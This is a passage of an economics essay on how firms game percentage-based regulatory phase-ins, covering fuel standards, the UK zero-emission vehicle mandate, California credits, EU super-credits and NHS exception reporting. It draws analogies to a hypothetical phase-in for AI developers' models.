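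Holland and colleagues write the general version as λ(β − s), where β is a fuel's emission rate and s is the permitted average. If β is 1 for a non-compliant unit and 0 for a compliant one, and s is 1 − r, their expression gives the same tax and subsidy.

With λ at $1,000 and a 25 percent requirement, the tax is $250 and the subsidy $750. The developer would then run S2 at a loss of up to $750 per unit of compute, but would withdraw F's units only if they earned less than $250 each. At 75 percent the tax is $750 and the subsidy $250, and at 100 percent there is no subsidy. In practice λ would also change from step to step. Yeh and colleagues point out that the fine for non-compliance caps the price of tradable credits, because a company won't pay more to comply than it would in fines.

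Renewable portfolio standards, which require a minimum percentage of electricity to come from renewable sources, are even closer to a phase-in. In Fischer's model (*Renewable Portfolio Standards*, 2009), each unit of non-renewable electricity needs r/(1 − r) certificates from renewable generators, where r is the required share. That is a third of a certificate at 25 percent and three certificates at 75 percent. Fischer finds that such a rule is more likely to lower the price of electricity when the percentage is low. A lower price saves customers money but also encourages them to use more electricity.

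### How total harm can rise

A rise in total use matters if compliant units still do some harm. An appendix to the fuel paper describes a hypothetical market in which a non-compliant unit causes 1 unit of harm and a compliant one causes 0.75. The two products are perfect substitutes, and compliant units cost more to make. Holland and colleagues worked out the cases that correspond to no rule, a 40 percent requirement and a 50 percent requirement. The other rows come from solving their equations for the remaining steps of a typical phase-in. All figures are rounded.

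| Required share | Non-compliant output | Compliant output | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule (13 percent comply anyway) | 47.3 | 7.3 | 52.7 |
| 25 percent | 44.4 | 14.8 | 55.6 |
| 40 percent | 35.8 | 23.9 | 53.7 |
| 50 percent | 27.3 | 27.3 | 47.7 |
| 75 percent | 7.4 | 22.2 | 24.1 |
| 100 percent | 0 | 9.5 | 7.1 |

At the 25 percent step, every company complies and non-compliant output falls, but total harm is about 5 percent higher than with no rule. The subsidy at this step is three times the tax, so producers add more than two compliant units for each non-compliant one they drop. Harm falls from the 50 percent step onwards, partly because compliant units are so expensive in this market that total output falls sharply.

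Over the four years of a 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent schedule, total harm would be roughly 36 percent lower than without the rule. The bad first year is worth accepting if the later steps take effect. If the legislature froze the schedule at 25 percent, the market would stay worse than it was before the rule.

These numbers show only that emissions can rise under such a standard. Holland and colleagues also simulated the US market for petrol and ethanol under seven sets of assumptions, with three levels of the standard for each. Emissions rose in one of the 21 cases, by 0.1 percent. That case combined the mildest standard with an ethanol supply that expanded easily and a petrol supply that barely shrank. A standard that cut carbon per unit of energy by 10 percent reduced total emissions by 11 to 45 percent.

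Evidence from actual percentage rules supports this. In *Do Renewable Portfolio Standards Deliver Cost-Effective Carbon Abatement?*, Greenstone and Nath (2020) compared US electricity markets with and without such standards and found carbon emissions 10 to 25 percent lower where they applied. Electricity prices were 11 percent higher seven years after a standard passed, largely because of indirect costs such as transmission, so the subsidy to renewable generators did not make power cheaper overall.

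The stronger objection to ratio rules is their cost. In the main fuel simulations, the 10 percent standard cost $307 to $2,272 per ton of carbon dioxide avoided. The same reduction cost $60 to $868 per ton when the rule divided current emissions by a fixed amount of past energy production, because companies could no longer loosen their limit by producing more energy.

A fixed base would not automatically do the same for an AI phase-in, because the effect depends on how the rule is worded. "At least 25 percent must comply" and "at most 75 percent may be non-compliant" are the same rule when the base is current output, but not when it is last year's output. With last year's output as the base, the "at most" version caps the number of non-compliant units, while the "at least" version only sets a minimum for compliant units and lets the company add as many non-compliant ones as it likes. Vehicle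 phase-ins that use past production take the "at least" form.

### When the result carries over

Any percentage requirement below 100 percent gives a company an incentive to pad or withhold if the base moves with the company's current activity. Holland and colleagues apply the same reasoning to school pass rates, which a school can raise by having fewer weak pupils sit the exam. The stronger result, that total harm may rise, holds only under further conditions.

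One is that compliant units remain harmful. If they do no harm and customers treat compliant and non-compliant units as substitutes, the rule can't increase non-compliant output. Non-compliant producers would need a higher price to expand despite the tax, but compliant producers would also expand at that price, and customers would not buy the larger total. The argument fails if the products are complements. For example, cheap access to S2 might attract businesses that then send their hardest problems to F.

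The inefficiency also depends on total output being able to grow. If customers would buy the same amount at any price, a percentage requirement could only change the mix of output, and the inefficiency would disappear. Demand for AI output is unlikely to be that rigid, and a developer can always increase total output by generating tokens for itself.

The subsidy can even be useful when a rule causes leakage, meaning that production moves to places the rule doesn't reach. Holland (2012), in *Emissions taxes versus intensity standards*, finds that a ratio rule can then do better than the best possible emissions tax, because the subsidy keeps output inside the regulated market. An earlier version of the work, *Taxes and Trading versus Intensity Standards*, reaches a similar conclusion for firms with market power, which already produce too little. Market power and leakage are both plausible in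 AI, where a handful of companies make frontier models and customers could switch to a foreign one.

Yeh and colleagues add that tradable standards strongly encourage innovation, an effect that a model with fixed costs leaves out. If the subsidy for S2 paid for research that later made F safe, the early padding would look much better in hindsight.

The fuel model fits AI least well in assuming that harm grows in proportion to output, so that two litres of petrol do twice the damage of one. Harm from misleading answers or faulty code might roughly follow this pattern. But someone who steals F's weights can misuse them regardless of how many tokens the developer sells, so halving F's output would not halve the danger.

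## Taking non-compliant units out of the base

Suppose a carmaker sells 100 cars in a year, 20 of them electric, and the law requires 22 percent. It can persuade two petrol customers to buy electric cars instead and reach 22 out of 100. Or it can sell ten fewer petrol cars, the minimum needed, and reach 20 out of 90, which is 22.2 percent. Withholding the ten cars adds no electric cars to the road. The ten customers wait, buy from someone else or keep the car they have.

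If the fine is £15,000 for each car over the limit, the maker owes £30,000 for missing the target by two. Withholding ten petrol cars avoids the fine, but is worthwhile only if those cars would have earned less than £3,000 each. Converting two sales from petrol to electric, for instance by discounting electric cars, also avoids the fine, and is worthwhile if it costs the maker less than £15,000 per sale. The 22 percent target and the £15,000 fine applied to carmakers in the United Kingdom in 2024.

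### The UK zero-emission vehicle mandate

The UK mandate requires a rising share of each maker's new cars and vans to have no exhaust emissions, which in practice means battery-electric vehicles. The percentages below come from the government's summary, *Updates to the Vehicle Emissions Trading Schemes (VETS) Order 2023* (2025). The last column shows how much of a shortfall a carmaker may cover by borrowing from its own future years.

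| Year | Cars | Vans | Borrowing limit for cars (share of registrations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 22 percent | 10 percent | 16.5 percent |
| 2025 | 28 percent | 16 percent | 19.6 percent |
| 2026 | 33 percent | 24 percent | 8.25 percent |
| 2027 | 38 percent | 34 percent | 7.6 percent |
| 2028 | 52 percent | 46 percent | 7.8 percent |
| 2029 | 66 percent | 58 percent | 6.6 percent |
| 2030 | 80 percent | 70 percent | None |

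Legally, the mandate limits the number of cars that aren't zero-emission. In 2024 the government gave each maker allowances equal to 78 percent of the cars it registered that year, and the maker had to hand one back for every car that wasn't zero-emission. An extra petrol car therefore brought in 0.78 of an allowance and used up a whole one. At £15,000 per missing allowance, the difference of 0.22 cost the maker £3,300, so the ratio rule acted as a hidden tax on that car. The figure is slightly higher than in the example above because the maker there had to withhold a whole number of cars rather than 9.1.

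A maker can keep a car out of one year's base by delivering it the next year, but the car then counts towards that year's base. A petrol car held from December 2024 to January 2025 would use up 0.28 of an allowance instead of 0.22. At £15,000 per allowance, the fine for that car would rise from £3,300 to £4,200. Even at £12,000, the rate to which the government later cut the payment, it would be £3,360. A maker that expected to pay the fine in both years therefore had nothing to gain from a delay. Delay made more sense for a maker that expected its electric sales to catch up or the government to soften the rules. The second expectation was reasonable, since the government opened a consultation on the mandate on 24 December 2024.

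### The claims about delayed petrol cars

The claim that carmakers were delaying cars came mainly from one dealer, Robert Forrester, the chief executive of the dealership chain Vertu Motors. In September 2024 he told The Daily Telegraph (*Petrol cars 'rationed to meet eco targets'*) that makers were restricting supplies of petrol and hybrid cars to avoid fines, and that customers ordering at some dealerships would not get their cars until February. In December he claimed in Auto Express (*ZEV Mandate to spoil Christmas*) that petrol cars already sold to thousands of customers were sitting in compounds because makers wanted to register them in January.

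Forrester would not name the makers. He was campaigning against the mandate and complained that ministers had refused to meet him, so he had a reason to make it look bad. But he runs one of the country's largest dealership chains and would know whether his customers' cars had arrived.

Four companies replied to Auto Express. Volkswagen said it was "absolutely not" holding up cars that customers had bought, Toyota described its deliveries as business as usual, and Mazda denied any delays even though only about 5 percent of its sales were electric. Stellantis, which owns Vauxhall, Peugeot, Citroën and Fiat, also denied delaying sold cars, but it had cut the supply of petrol cars to the UK. Cutting supply is also a form of withholding, at an earlier stage.

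Registration figures can partly test whether makers held back petrol cars. In December 2024, 59,455 petrol cars were registered, 20.9 percent fewer than a year earlier, while electric cars took 31 percent of the market. Curry (2025), in *Growth for UK new-car market in 2024*, suggested that some makers might have held back other cars while rushing out electric ones, and that the January figures would show how many. If thousands of petrol cars had been waiting in compounds, petrol registrations should have surged in January.

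Petrol registrations in January were 70,075, down 15.3 percent on the year before. Auto Repair Focus (2025) took this as clear evidence that brands had not held petrol cars back, but the figures don't quite support that firm a conclusion. Petrol registrations normally rise from December to January. They rose by about 10 percent the previous winter and by about 18 percent this time. At the earlier rate, roughly 4,600 fewer petrol cars would have been registered in January.

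That number is consistent with Forrester's "thousands", but the comparison uses only one previous winter, and the gap could easily be chance. Adding 4,600 petrol cars to the 2024 total would have lowered the electric share of the whole market only from 19.56 to 19.51 percent, although the effect on a single maker could have been larger. Comparing December with January also can't detect whether a maker restricted petrol cars steadily from the summer onwards.

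The change was more visible in electric cars, whose share fell from 31 percent in December 2024 to 21.3 percent in January 2025, below even the previous year's target, according to the Society of Motor Manufacturers and Traders, the carmakers' trade body (SMMT, 2025). Electric registrations fell by about 32 percent between the two months, compared with about 25 percent a year earlier. Makers had probably brought some electric sales forward to count them in 2024. The share fell again the following winter, to 20.6 percent in January 2026, after makers had pushed to meet their targets at the end of 2025 (Newswav, 2026).

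### Stellantis and Ford

Stellantis's own statements are much better evidence of withholding. Its UK head, Maria Grazia Davino, told Car Dealer Magazine that the company would not pay fines and would cut the supply of combustion cars if it had to. Later in 2024 another Stellantis executive, Jean-Philippe Imparato, told Autocar that the company had met its target by reducing combustion sales. He said it had lost three points of market share but had protected its profits. Vauxhall's sales fell 17 percent (about 12,500 cars) in the first nine months of the year, and sales of its best-selling model, the Corsa, fell 31 percent.

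In January 2025, Stellantis (2025) gave a different explanation, crediting strong sales of electric vehicles, which had grown by 59 percent to 39,492 cars. It also said it had complied without using alternative methods. Both explanations can be partly true, since this one concerns the number of compliant cars and the other concerns the base.

The official figures allow a rough estimate of how much each contributed. According to the Department for Transport's *Vehicle Emissions Trading Schemes (VETS) 2024 final compliance information* (2026), Stellantis registered 192,658 cars in the 2024 scheme year, of which 38,606 (20 percent) were zero-emission. If Vauxhall had sold the missing 12,500 cars and all of them had been petrol, the share would have been 18.8 percent, so withholding may have added about 1.2 percentage points. That estimate is probably too high for Vauxhall, because some of its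 lost sales must have had other causes, but it leaves out any cuts at Peugeot, Citroën and the other brands.

The same figures don't fit Stellantis's claim about alternative methods very well. Its 20 percent share was below the 22 percent target, so the company needed other help to comply, most likely from a provision that lets a maker count lower carbon emissions from its petrol and hybrid cars towards the electric target. Stellantis also acquired a net 10,000 allowances from other makers in the trading period, although it may have saved these for later years.

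Ford considered withholding combustion cars from the UK and seems to have decided against it. Martin Sander, its European head, said in May 2024 that Ford would neither pay penalties nor sell electric cars at huge losses, and that the only alternative was to send fewer combustion cars to the UK and sell them elsewhere (CAR magazine's *Ford could cut UK ICE sales to meet EV sales targets* (2024)). He did not mention the option of paying a competitor for allowances. Ford's UK head, Lisa Brankin, later promised that the company would not restrict combustion sales (Autocar's *Ford won't limit ICE sales to hit ZEV mandate targets* (2024)). Ford finished the year with an electric share of only 8.7 percent and acquired 12,833 allowances.

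### Why the market complied at 19.8 percent

Zero-emission cars made up 19.8 percent of the cars covered by the mandate in 2024, short of the 22 percent target. Converting lower carbon emissions into credit added the equivalent of 4.7 percentage points, and borrowing added 1.2. This brought the total to 25.7 percent, so the market as a whole exceeded the target, and carmakers saved many allowances for later. Vans followed the same pattern, with 6.8 percent zero-emission against a 10 percent target and another 5.3 points from conversion.

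Makers can save surplus allowances for up to three years or sell them at any price. They must repay borrowed ones by 2030 with 3.5 percent annual interest. In 2024 they traded about 39,000 car allowances, of which Tesla gave up 24,533. According to the Department for Transport, the average price was less than a third of the £15,000 fine, or under £5,000. At that price, registering an extra petrol car cost a maker at most £1,100, compared with £3,300 if it paid the fine. Many petrol cars presumably earn more than £1,100, so a maker that could easily buy allowances had little financial reason to hold back petrol cars from sale.

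Makers did not know the price in advance, however, and could hardly plan their year around allowances that a competitor might refuse to sell. This may explain why some restricted supplies even though there turned out to be allowances to spare. Makers also spent heavily on discounts, which SMMT put at more than £4.5 billion in 2024 and called unsustainable.

### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

The government amended the mandate in October 2025 without changing the yearly percentages. It lowered the payment for missing a target to £12,000 per car, starting in 2025. It also let makers borrow allowances and convert carbon savings until 2029 instead of 2026.

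A second review began in August 2026. Reuters' *Britain considers easing 2030 zero-emission vehicle targets* (2026) describes four options, three of which would cut the 2030 car target from 80 to 50 percent. The fourth would keep the percentages and add flexibility. In November, Primary Ignition's *DfT consultation puts the 2030 ZEV target at 80%* (2026) cited reports of a cut to around 60 percent, while a government spokesperson said ministers had decided nothing. By early December, according to Auto Express' *UK hits EV sales targets!* (2026), the rumoured figure was 40 percent and the review was still open.

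The two sides disagree about whether makers need the relief. The trade body points out that electric cars had only 26.6 percent of the market in the first ten months of 2026, against a target of 33 percent. Strong sales in November raised the figure for the year to 27.1 percent. But Topping (2026), the chair of the government's climate advisers, argued in a letter, *Nigel Topping CMG to the Rt Hon Heidi Alexander MP*, that the market was growing faster than the mandate required. The flexibilities explain most of the difference. A maker that borrowed as much as the rules allow would need an electric share of only 24.75 percent in 2026, even before converting any carbon savings. So the average maker could comply, but it would have to repay what it borrowed just as the targets became much steeper.

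Makers would then have more reason to withhold non-electric cars. With an 80 percent target and no borrowing, each extra non-electric car would cost a maker £9,600 in 2030 at the current fine, compared with £6,000 if the government cut the target to 50 percent.

### Sending the cars to another state

A company can also remove a product from the base by selling it somewhere else. California sets its own limits on vehicle emissions, and in 2023 another 13 states followed them. Its greenhouse gas rules limited average emissions instead of requiring a percentage of compliant vehicles, but a maker could lower its average in the same way, by selling fewer of its highest-emitting vehicles in the states that applied them.

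Stellantis warned its dealers in May 2023 that it might have to send fewer petrol vehicles to states that follow California's rules and more to the rest, according to Reuters' *Stellantis may ship fewer gas-powered vehicles to U.S. states* (2023). By June it was doing so. For models sold in both petrol and plug-in hybrid versions, it stopped allocating the petrol version to dealers in the 14 states with those rules and stopped allocating the hybrid to dealers elsewhere (*Stellantis No Longer Allocating New Gas-Only Variants to Dealers in 14 States*). Buyers could still order the version they wanted, travel to another state or wait for dealers to exchange vehicles.

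Suppose the company sells 100 vehicles inside the 14 states and 100 outside, with 20 hybrids in each group. If it swaps ten petrol vehicles from inside for ten hybrids from outside, the hybrid share inside rises from 20 to 30 percent, but the national total is still 40 hybrids out of 200 vehicles. Greenhouse gases do the same damage wherever a car emits them, so a one-for-one swap would do nothing for the climate. Swapping is also more efficient for the company than withholding alone, because it adds compliant vehicles as well as removing non-compliant ones.

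The 14 states had about 36 percent of the US population, so many such exchanges were possible. Dealers worried that customers would also buy out of state themselves. Brian Maas, president of California's association of new car dealers, told The Truth About Cars (*Stellantis Limiting Availability of Gasoline Models by State Emission Rules*, 2023) that people who wanted a petrol Jeep Wrangler would buy it in Reno, Las Vegas or Phoenix. A Californian who did this would drive the car in California, but the sale would count elsewhere.

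Stellantis blamed the sales base used to measure its compliance. Several competitors had a voluntary agreement with California that measured them on their national sales, while Stellantis was measured only on its sales in the 14 states, as CarSifu reported. A hybrid sold in Texas therefore counted towards those competitors' compliance but not Stellantis's. Stellantis said it had tried to join the agreement but California had refused. The state's regulator replied that carmakers could comply with existing technology and that how they did so was a business decision (BNN Bloomberg).

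Stellantis could have improved its vehicles instead of moving them around, but moving them would have been pointless under a national base. According to Fortune (2024), the company reached its own agreement with California in March 2024 and accepted the state's standards, which require zero-emission and plug-in hybrid vehicles to make up 68 percent of sales by 2030.

### Turning a car into a truck

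The usual example of reclassification is the Chrysler PT Cruiser, a small car that went on sale in 2000. US fuel economy law sets separate standards for cars and light trucks, which at the time were 27.5 and 20.7 miles per gallon. The PT Cruiser qualified as a light truck because removing its rear seats left a flat floor for cargo.

Such a vehicle can improve two averages at once. Suppose a maker sells 50,000 cars that get 30 miles per gallon, 50,000 that get 25, and 100,000 trucks that get 20. The law averages fuel used per mile, which gives the following results.

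| | Car average | Truck average | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 27.5 | 20.7 | None |
| Before reclassification | 27.3 | 20.0 | 23.1 |
| After the 25 mpg cars become trucks | 30.0 | 21.4 | 23.1 |

The maker misses both standards before it reclassifies some cars as trucks and meets both afterwards, without saving any petrol. Both averages rise because those cars are among its least efficient cars but more efficient than its trucks. NHTSA later narrowed the definition of a light truck. From the 2012 model year, a vehicle can qualify by having removable or folding seats only if it has at least three rows of seats, which rules out this route for a two-row car like the PT Cruiser.

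We can't tell from the PT Cruiser how common this is, or even what Chrysler would have built without the rule, because customers may also like removable seats. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, measured a similar response in Japan. Fuel economy targets there become easier in steps as cars get heavier, so a maker can qualify for an easier target by adding a little weight.

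Without such a rule, the weights of different cars should form a fairly smooth distribution. Ito and Sallee instead found clusters just above the weights where the target became easier. When the government moved the steps, the clusters moved with them, which customers' tastes can't easily explain. They estimated that makers had increased the weight of about 10 percent of vehicles, by an average of 110 kilograms. The exact numbers depend on what the distribution would have looked like without the rule, which nobody can observe. Unlike relabelling a product on paper, adding weight also made the vehicles worse, since a heavier car uses more fuel and is more dangerous to whoever it hits.

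### Patients left out of the count

Some exclusions are necessary, which makes it harder to tell when a company is abusing them. An AI rule might reasonably leave out a developer's internal use. For a time, the EU ignored the highest-emitting 5 percent of each maker's cars when calculating average emissions. The best evidence on how people use discretionary exclusions comes from British medicine.

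Since 2004 the National Health Service has paid family doctors partly according to the share of their eligible patients who receive certain care or reach certain results, such as controlled blood pressure. Doctors could remove a patient from the denominator by exempting them from a target, which was known as exception reporting. Suppose a practice has controlled blood pressure in 60 of its 100 patients with high blood pressure, and its payment rises until the share reaches 70 percent. The practice can treat ten more patients successfully, or it can exempt 15 of the other 40 and report 60 out of 85, which is 70.6 percent.

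Doctors had good reasons to exempt people. A patient might refuse treatment, fail to respond to repeated invitations, be allergic to the drug or already be on the highest dose they could tolerate. Someone who was dying might gain nothing from another medicine. Without exemptions, the payment would have rewarded doctors for pressing unsuitable treatment on these patients or for avoiding them.

*Doctor Behaviour under a Pay for Performance Contract* (Gravelle, Sutton and Ma, 2010) tested whether financial incentives affected exemptions, using data from Scottish practices in the first two years of the scheme. Payment stopped rising once a practice reached the upper threshold for a target, so only practices below it could gain from further exemptions. Medical reasons for exempting patients should not depend on which side of the threshold a practice was on. After allowing for other differences,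 the study found that practices below the threshold in the first year exempted more patients in the second. This suggests that some doctors exempted patients for the money, but it doesn't identify which ones. Practices that missed their targets may also have had more patients who were genuinely hard to treat, or have checked their records more carefully the next year.

The total effect seems to have been modest. *Exclusion of Patients from Pay-for-Performance Targets by English Physicians* (2008), by a team that Tim Doran led and that also included Gravelle, covered more than 8,000 English practices. The median practice exempted 5.3 percent of its patients, and the team estimated that exemptions accounted for about 1.5 percent of the scheme's cost. They found little evidence of widespread gaming. Doctors exempted patients most often from targets for giving a treatment or achieving a result,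 and least often from those for routine checks. Honest doctors would do this, because many more patients have a medical reason to avoid a drug than to avoid a blood pressure reading. Doctors who wanted the money would probably have done the same, since the treatment and result targets were also the hardest to meet.

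## Raising the compliant count with cheap units, multipliers and credits

A company that wants to keep selling non-compliant products can leave them in the base and raise its compliant count by adding cheap compliant units, using multipliers, or claiming partial credit for units that don't fully meet the standard. California's zero-emission vehicle mandate has allowed all three, so its percentages have been a poor guide to the number of electric cars on the road.

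### Golf carts and natural gas

Green Car Journal reported that the mandate originally required zero-emission vehicles to make up 2 percent of the largest carmakers' new models for sale in California in 1998, and more in later years. The industry fought the mandate, and by January 2001 the requirement was 10 percent, starting in 2003.

The mandate required far fewer vehicles than this percentage implies. In its history of the mandate, the California Air Resources Board (2026), the state's regulator, puts the 2001 requirement at between 4,450 and 15,450 zero-emission vehicles. Even 15,450 is 10 percent of only 154,500 vehicles, and the large carmakers sold far more than that in the state. Credits presumably explain both the low numbers and the wide range. Some credits went to cars with exhaust emissions. Honda's 2001 Civic GX, which burned natural gas, was the first car to qualify as an "advanced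 technology partial credit zero-emission vehicle", and a hybrid Civic followed.

Neighbourhood electric vehicles, which are small, slow cars for local trips and often little more than golf carts, earned more generous credits. A maker earned four credits for each one it sold in the 2001 and 2002 model years and could save the credits for later, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Air Resources Board Proposes Revisions to ZEV Mandate* (2001). A maker that would need 4,000 credits could therefore earn them all by selling 1,000 of these vehicles before the mandate took effect, without offering any ordinary electric cars.

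The little cars had zero emissions, so nobody was cheating. But a household that bought one for trips to the shops would still need another car for the freeway, most likely a petrol one. In December 2001 the regulator proposed a limit of 75 percent on the use of saved credits. Later rules cut the credit to 0.15 per vehicle, according to DieselNet's *Light-Duty ZEV Emission Standard*, so a maker had to sell almost 27 of them to earn what one had earned in 2002.

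Automotive Fleet reported that the regulator's staff also proposed a larger exchange, which would reduce the requirement to 2,500 zero-emission vehicles and have carmakers sell 75,000 petrol-electric hybrids between 2012 and 2014 instead. That is 30 hybrids for every zero-emission vehicle still required. The exchange may have made sense for reducing pollution, since tens of thousands of slightly cleaner cars can save more fuel than a few thousand electric ones, but it made less sense if the mandate was meant to get carmakers to develop electric cars.

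### Swapping the same battery 25 times

California gave extra credits to zero-emission cars that could refuel about as quickly as a petrol car. For the highest category, a car had to be able to regain 285 miles of range within 15 minutes. Tesla had designed its Model S so that a machine could swap the empty battery for a charged one, and according to Green Car Reports, this ability earned Tesla the maximum number of credits per car. Without the credits it sold to other carmakers, Tesla would have made a loss in the first quarter of 2013.

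Some competitors complained that Tesla didn't really meet the fast-refuelling requirement. The regulator decided that credits should depend on how people used the cars, not on what the cars could do in theory. CleanTechnica (2014) reported that the maximum would rise from seven credits to nine, but that even the Model S with the largest battery would not immediately qualify for the new maximum.

The new version required a maker to document real battery swaps, but a single car could earn credits for up to 25 of them within a year. The only other limit was that credited swaps couldn't outnumber the eligible cars in the maker's fleet. A maker could therefore swap the batteries of 4 percent of its cars 25 times each and earn as many credits as if every car had used a swap station once.

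The California Air Resources Board's *Proposed Amendment to the ZEV Regulation Fast Refueling Credit Provision* (2015) estimated how many credits battery swapping could add. It assumed that makers would sell 20,000 eligible cars from the 2017 model year and that 600 of them would use a swap station. The 20,000 cars would earn four basic credits each, or 80,000 in total. If each of the 600 cars swapped batteries 25 times, at five credits per swap, they would add 75,000. Swaps by 3 percent of the cars would therefore almost double the total credits without adding any electric cars to the road.

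At the regulator's price of $3,500 per credit, the extra credits would bring in $262.5 million. If only one swap per car counted, the 600 cars would earn 3,000 extra credits, worth $10.5 million. The regulator proposed the one-swap limit for the 2017 model year, explicitly to prevent "gaming".

The $262.5 million was a projection based on deliberately generous assumptions, and nobody in the regulator's data earned that amount this way. California had only one swap station at the time. The regulator also estimated that a car with a 300-mile range would make only about ten trips a year long enough to need a swap. At ten swaps each, the 600 cars would earn 30,000 extra credits. The episode still shows why it is hard to correct a credit, because the regulator replaced a credit for a capability that drivers hardly used with one for an event that a company could repeat.

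From the 2018 model year, the state planned to drop fast refuelling and base credits on range. The table compares the successive rules.

| Vehicle | Credits per vehicle | Vehicles needed for 1,000 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood electric vehicle, 2001 and 2002 | 4 | 250 |
| Neighbourhood electric vehicle, later rules | 0.15 | 6,667 |
| 300-mile electric car, 2017, no swap | 4 | 250 |
| 300-mile electric car, 2017, one swap | 9 | 112 |
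| 250-mile electric car, 2018 onwards | 3 | 334 |

For a short time, a golf cart earned as much credit as a 300-mile electric car would 15 years later. The range formula is more sensible, but it still gives most electric cars several credits. A maker that sells 100,000 vehicles and owes credits equal to 20 percent of its sales can comply with 6,667 electric cars that have a 250-mile range, or 6.7 percent of its sales.

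Something similar happened under California's zero-emission vehicle mandate, where credits were so plentiful that some carmakers could comply with zero-emission cars at only 6 percent of their sales, according to Teslarati's *California ZEV rule changes could penalize Tesla*. The state was aiming for 15.4 percent by 2025. Dan Sperling, a member of the California Air Resources Board, said the board was inclined to toughen the mandate. One remedy is to raise the percentage. Another is to set a minimum that companies must meet with the intended product. The board's 2013 proposals included such a minimum, so a carmaker would still need some credits from zero-emission vehicles, however many other credits it had.

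### Europe's 95 percent rule and super-credits

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2019) set a target of 95 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre for the average new car from 2020. In 2020, each maker could leave out the 5 percent of its new cars with the highest emissions. From 2021, all new cars counted.

The regulation also gave makers super-credits. A car that emitted less than 50 g/km, usually an electric car or a plug-in hybrid, counted as two cars in 2020, 1.67 in 2021 and 1.33 in 2022. The extra cars also counted in the denominator. Over the three years, super-credits could lower a maker's average by at most 7.5 g/km.

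Take a fleet of five electric cars with no emissions, 90 petrol cars at 105 g/km and five large SUVs at 200 g/km:

| Method | Calculation | Average (g/km) |
|---|---|---|
| Count every car once | 10,450 ÷ 100 | 104.5 |
| Leave out the five SUVs | 9,450 ÷ 95 | 99.5 |
| Count the electric cars twice | 10,450 ÷ 105 | 99.5 |
| Do both | 9,450 ÷ 100 | 94.5 |

The maker meets the 95 g/km target with a fleet whose actual average is 104.5. The two provisions lower the official average as much as replacing the five SUVs with five more electric cars would. The maker also has no regulatory reason to reduce the SUVs' emissions. If they emitted 300 g/km instead of 200, the actual average would rise to 109.5 and the official one would stay at 94.5.

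The effect on the whole market was about as large. Transport & Environment's *Analysis of emissions from new cars in 2020* (2021) found that new cars emitted 108 g/km on average in 2020, which the official calculation reduced to 95.6. Leaving out the highest emitters lowered the average by 3.7 g/km. Most makers used all 7.5 g/km of their super-credits in the first year, and credits for devices such as efficient lights took off another 0.8 on average. Since heavier cars have easier targets, the average target was 97.7 g/km instead of 95. No maker met its target without these flexibilities.

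Transport & Environment campaigns for stricter standards, but its estimate seems sound. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, arrived at nearly the same figures, a fall from 108 to 96 g/km, in *CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in Europe* (2021). Even with this help, six individual carmakers, including Subaru and Jaguar Land Rover, missed their emissions targets, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/2087* (2022). So did the groups that Suzuki and Volkswagen had formed with other companies to comply jointly.

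Credits can also make progress look faster. ICCT's *The role of the European Union’s vehicle CO2 standards* reports that average emissions fell 21 percent between 2019 and 2020. That figure matches a fall from 122 to 96 g/km, so it appears to include the credits. Measured emissions fell by about 12 percent.

The EU made a different concession in 2025, when the target became 15 percent stricter. An amendment lets makers meet it on average over 2025 to 2027 instead of every year, with each year weighted by the number of vehicles registered. If the target is 90 g/km and sales stay level, a maker whose fleet averages 96, 90 and 84 g/km in the three years complies. The maker has to make up for a bad first year with better ones, whereas it never has to make up for a super-credit.

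The amendment also gives companies until the end of 2027 to agree to combine their fleets for 2025 or 2026. The usual deadline is the end of the first year that the agreement covers. A maker that has missed its target can therefore look for a cleaner partner once it knows the figures for both.

### An extra half for air bags

US regulators used a multiplier in a safety phase-in as early as 1984. Only 12.5 percent of people wore seat belts at the time, according to a later NHTSA account, so the government decided to require automatic restraints, which protect people in the front seats even if they do nothing. An automatic belt, for instance, moves into place when the door closes.

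NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) set this schedule:

| Cars built from | Share with automatic restraints | Share needed if all of them have air bags |
|---|---|---|
| September 1986 | 10 percent | 6.7 percent |
| September 1987 | 25 percent | 16.7 percent |
| September 1988 | 40 percent | 26.7 percent |
| September 1989 | 100 percent | 100 percent |

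The last column is lower during the phase-in because a car that protected its driver automatically without a belt counted as one and a half cars. The credit wasn't limited to air bags. It also covered "passive interiors", which protect people through the design of the cabin. (The whole requirement would have lapsed if states with two-thirds of the US population had passed suitable seat belt laws by April 1989.)

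The Department of Transportation wanted to encourage companies to develop systems that didn't rely entirely on belts. It explained that these systems could prevent many more deaths and injuries, partly because the public would probably find them less intrusive. This was reasonable, because carmakers were planning to use automatic belts, and owners could disconnect some types.

The credit lets a maker build two cars with air bags in place of three with automatic belts. For the exchange to save at least as many lives, an air bag car has to prevent at least one and a half times as many deaths as a belt car. That is plausible if many owners disconnect their belts, but doubtful otherwise. An exchange that results in more deaths at first might still be worthwhile if it leads to better air bags later.

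The extra half credit did not settle the choice of technology. NHTSA notes that the rules accepted either system through the 1980s, and Congress ordered air bags in 1991. The credit may have given some companies useful experience before then, but its effect is hard to separate from that of customers' growing interest in air bags or the expectation of stricter rules.

### Exempt cars that count as compliant

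A regulator can also let units that don't have to comply count as compliant. US theft-prevention rules require makers of certain vehicles to mark the major parts so that police can trace stolen parts. When NHTSA extended the requirement to more vehicles, it set a one-year intermediate step from September 2006. During that year, makers had to mark only enough vehicle lines to make up at least 50 percent of their production of the newly covered vehicles.

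The Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers asked whether this meant half of the vehicles or half of the lines. It gave the example of a maker with seven lines:

| Line | Annual production |
|---|---|
| A | 500,000 |
| B | 300,000 |
| C and D | 200,000 each |
| E, F and G | 100,000 each |
| Total | 1,500,000 |

NHTSA replied in August 2005 that it meant half of the vehicles. If it had meant half of the lines, the maker could have marked D, E, F and G, which are four of the seven lines but only a third of the vehicles. (The letter says "D through F", but its totals include G.) NHTSA also required a maker to mark every vehicle in any line it chose, so the maker couldn't stop partway through the year once it had passed 50 percent.

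The Alliance's second question concerned exempt lines, and here the answer was much more lenient. NHTSA can exempt a line that has an effective anti-theft device as standard equipment. The letter confirms that exempt lines belong in both the compliant count and the base. If B is exempt and the maker marks only A, the result depends entirely on this choice:

| Treatment of line B | Calculation | Compliance share |
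|---|---|---|
| In the compliant count and the base | 800,000 ÷ 1,500,000 | 53 percent |
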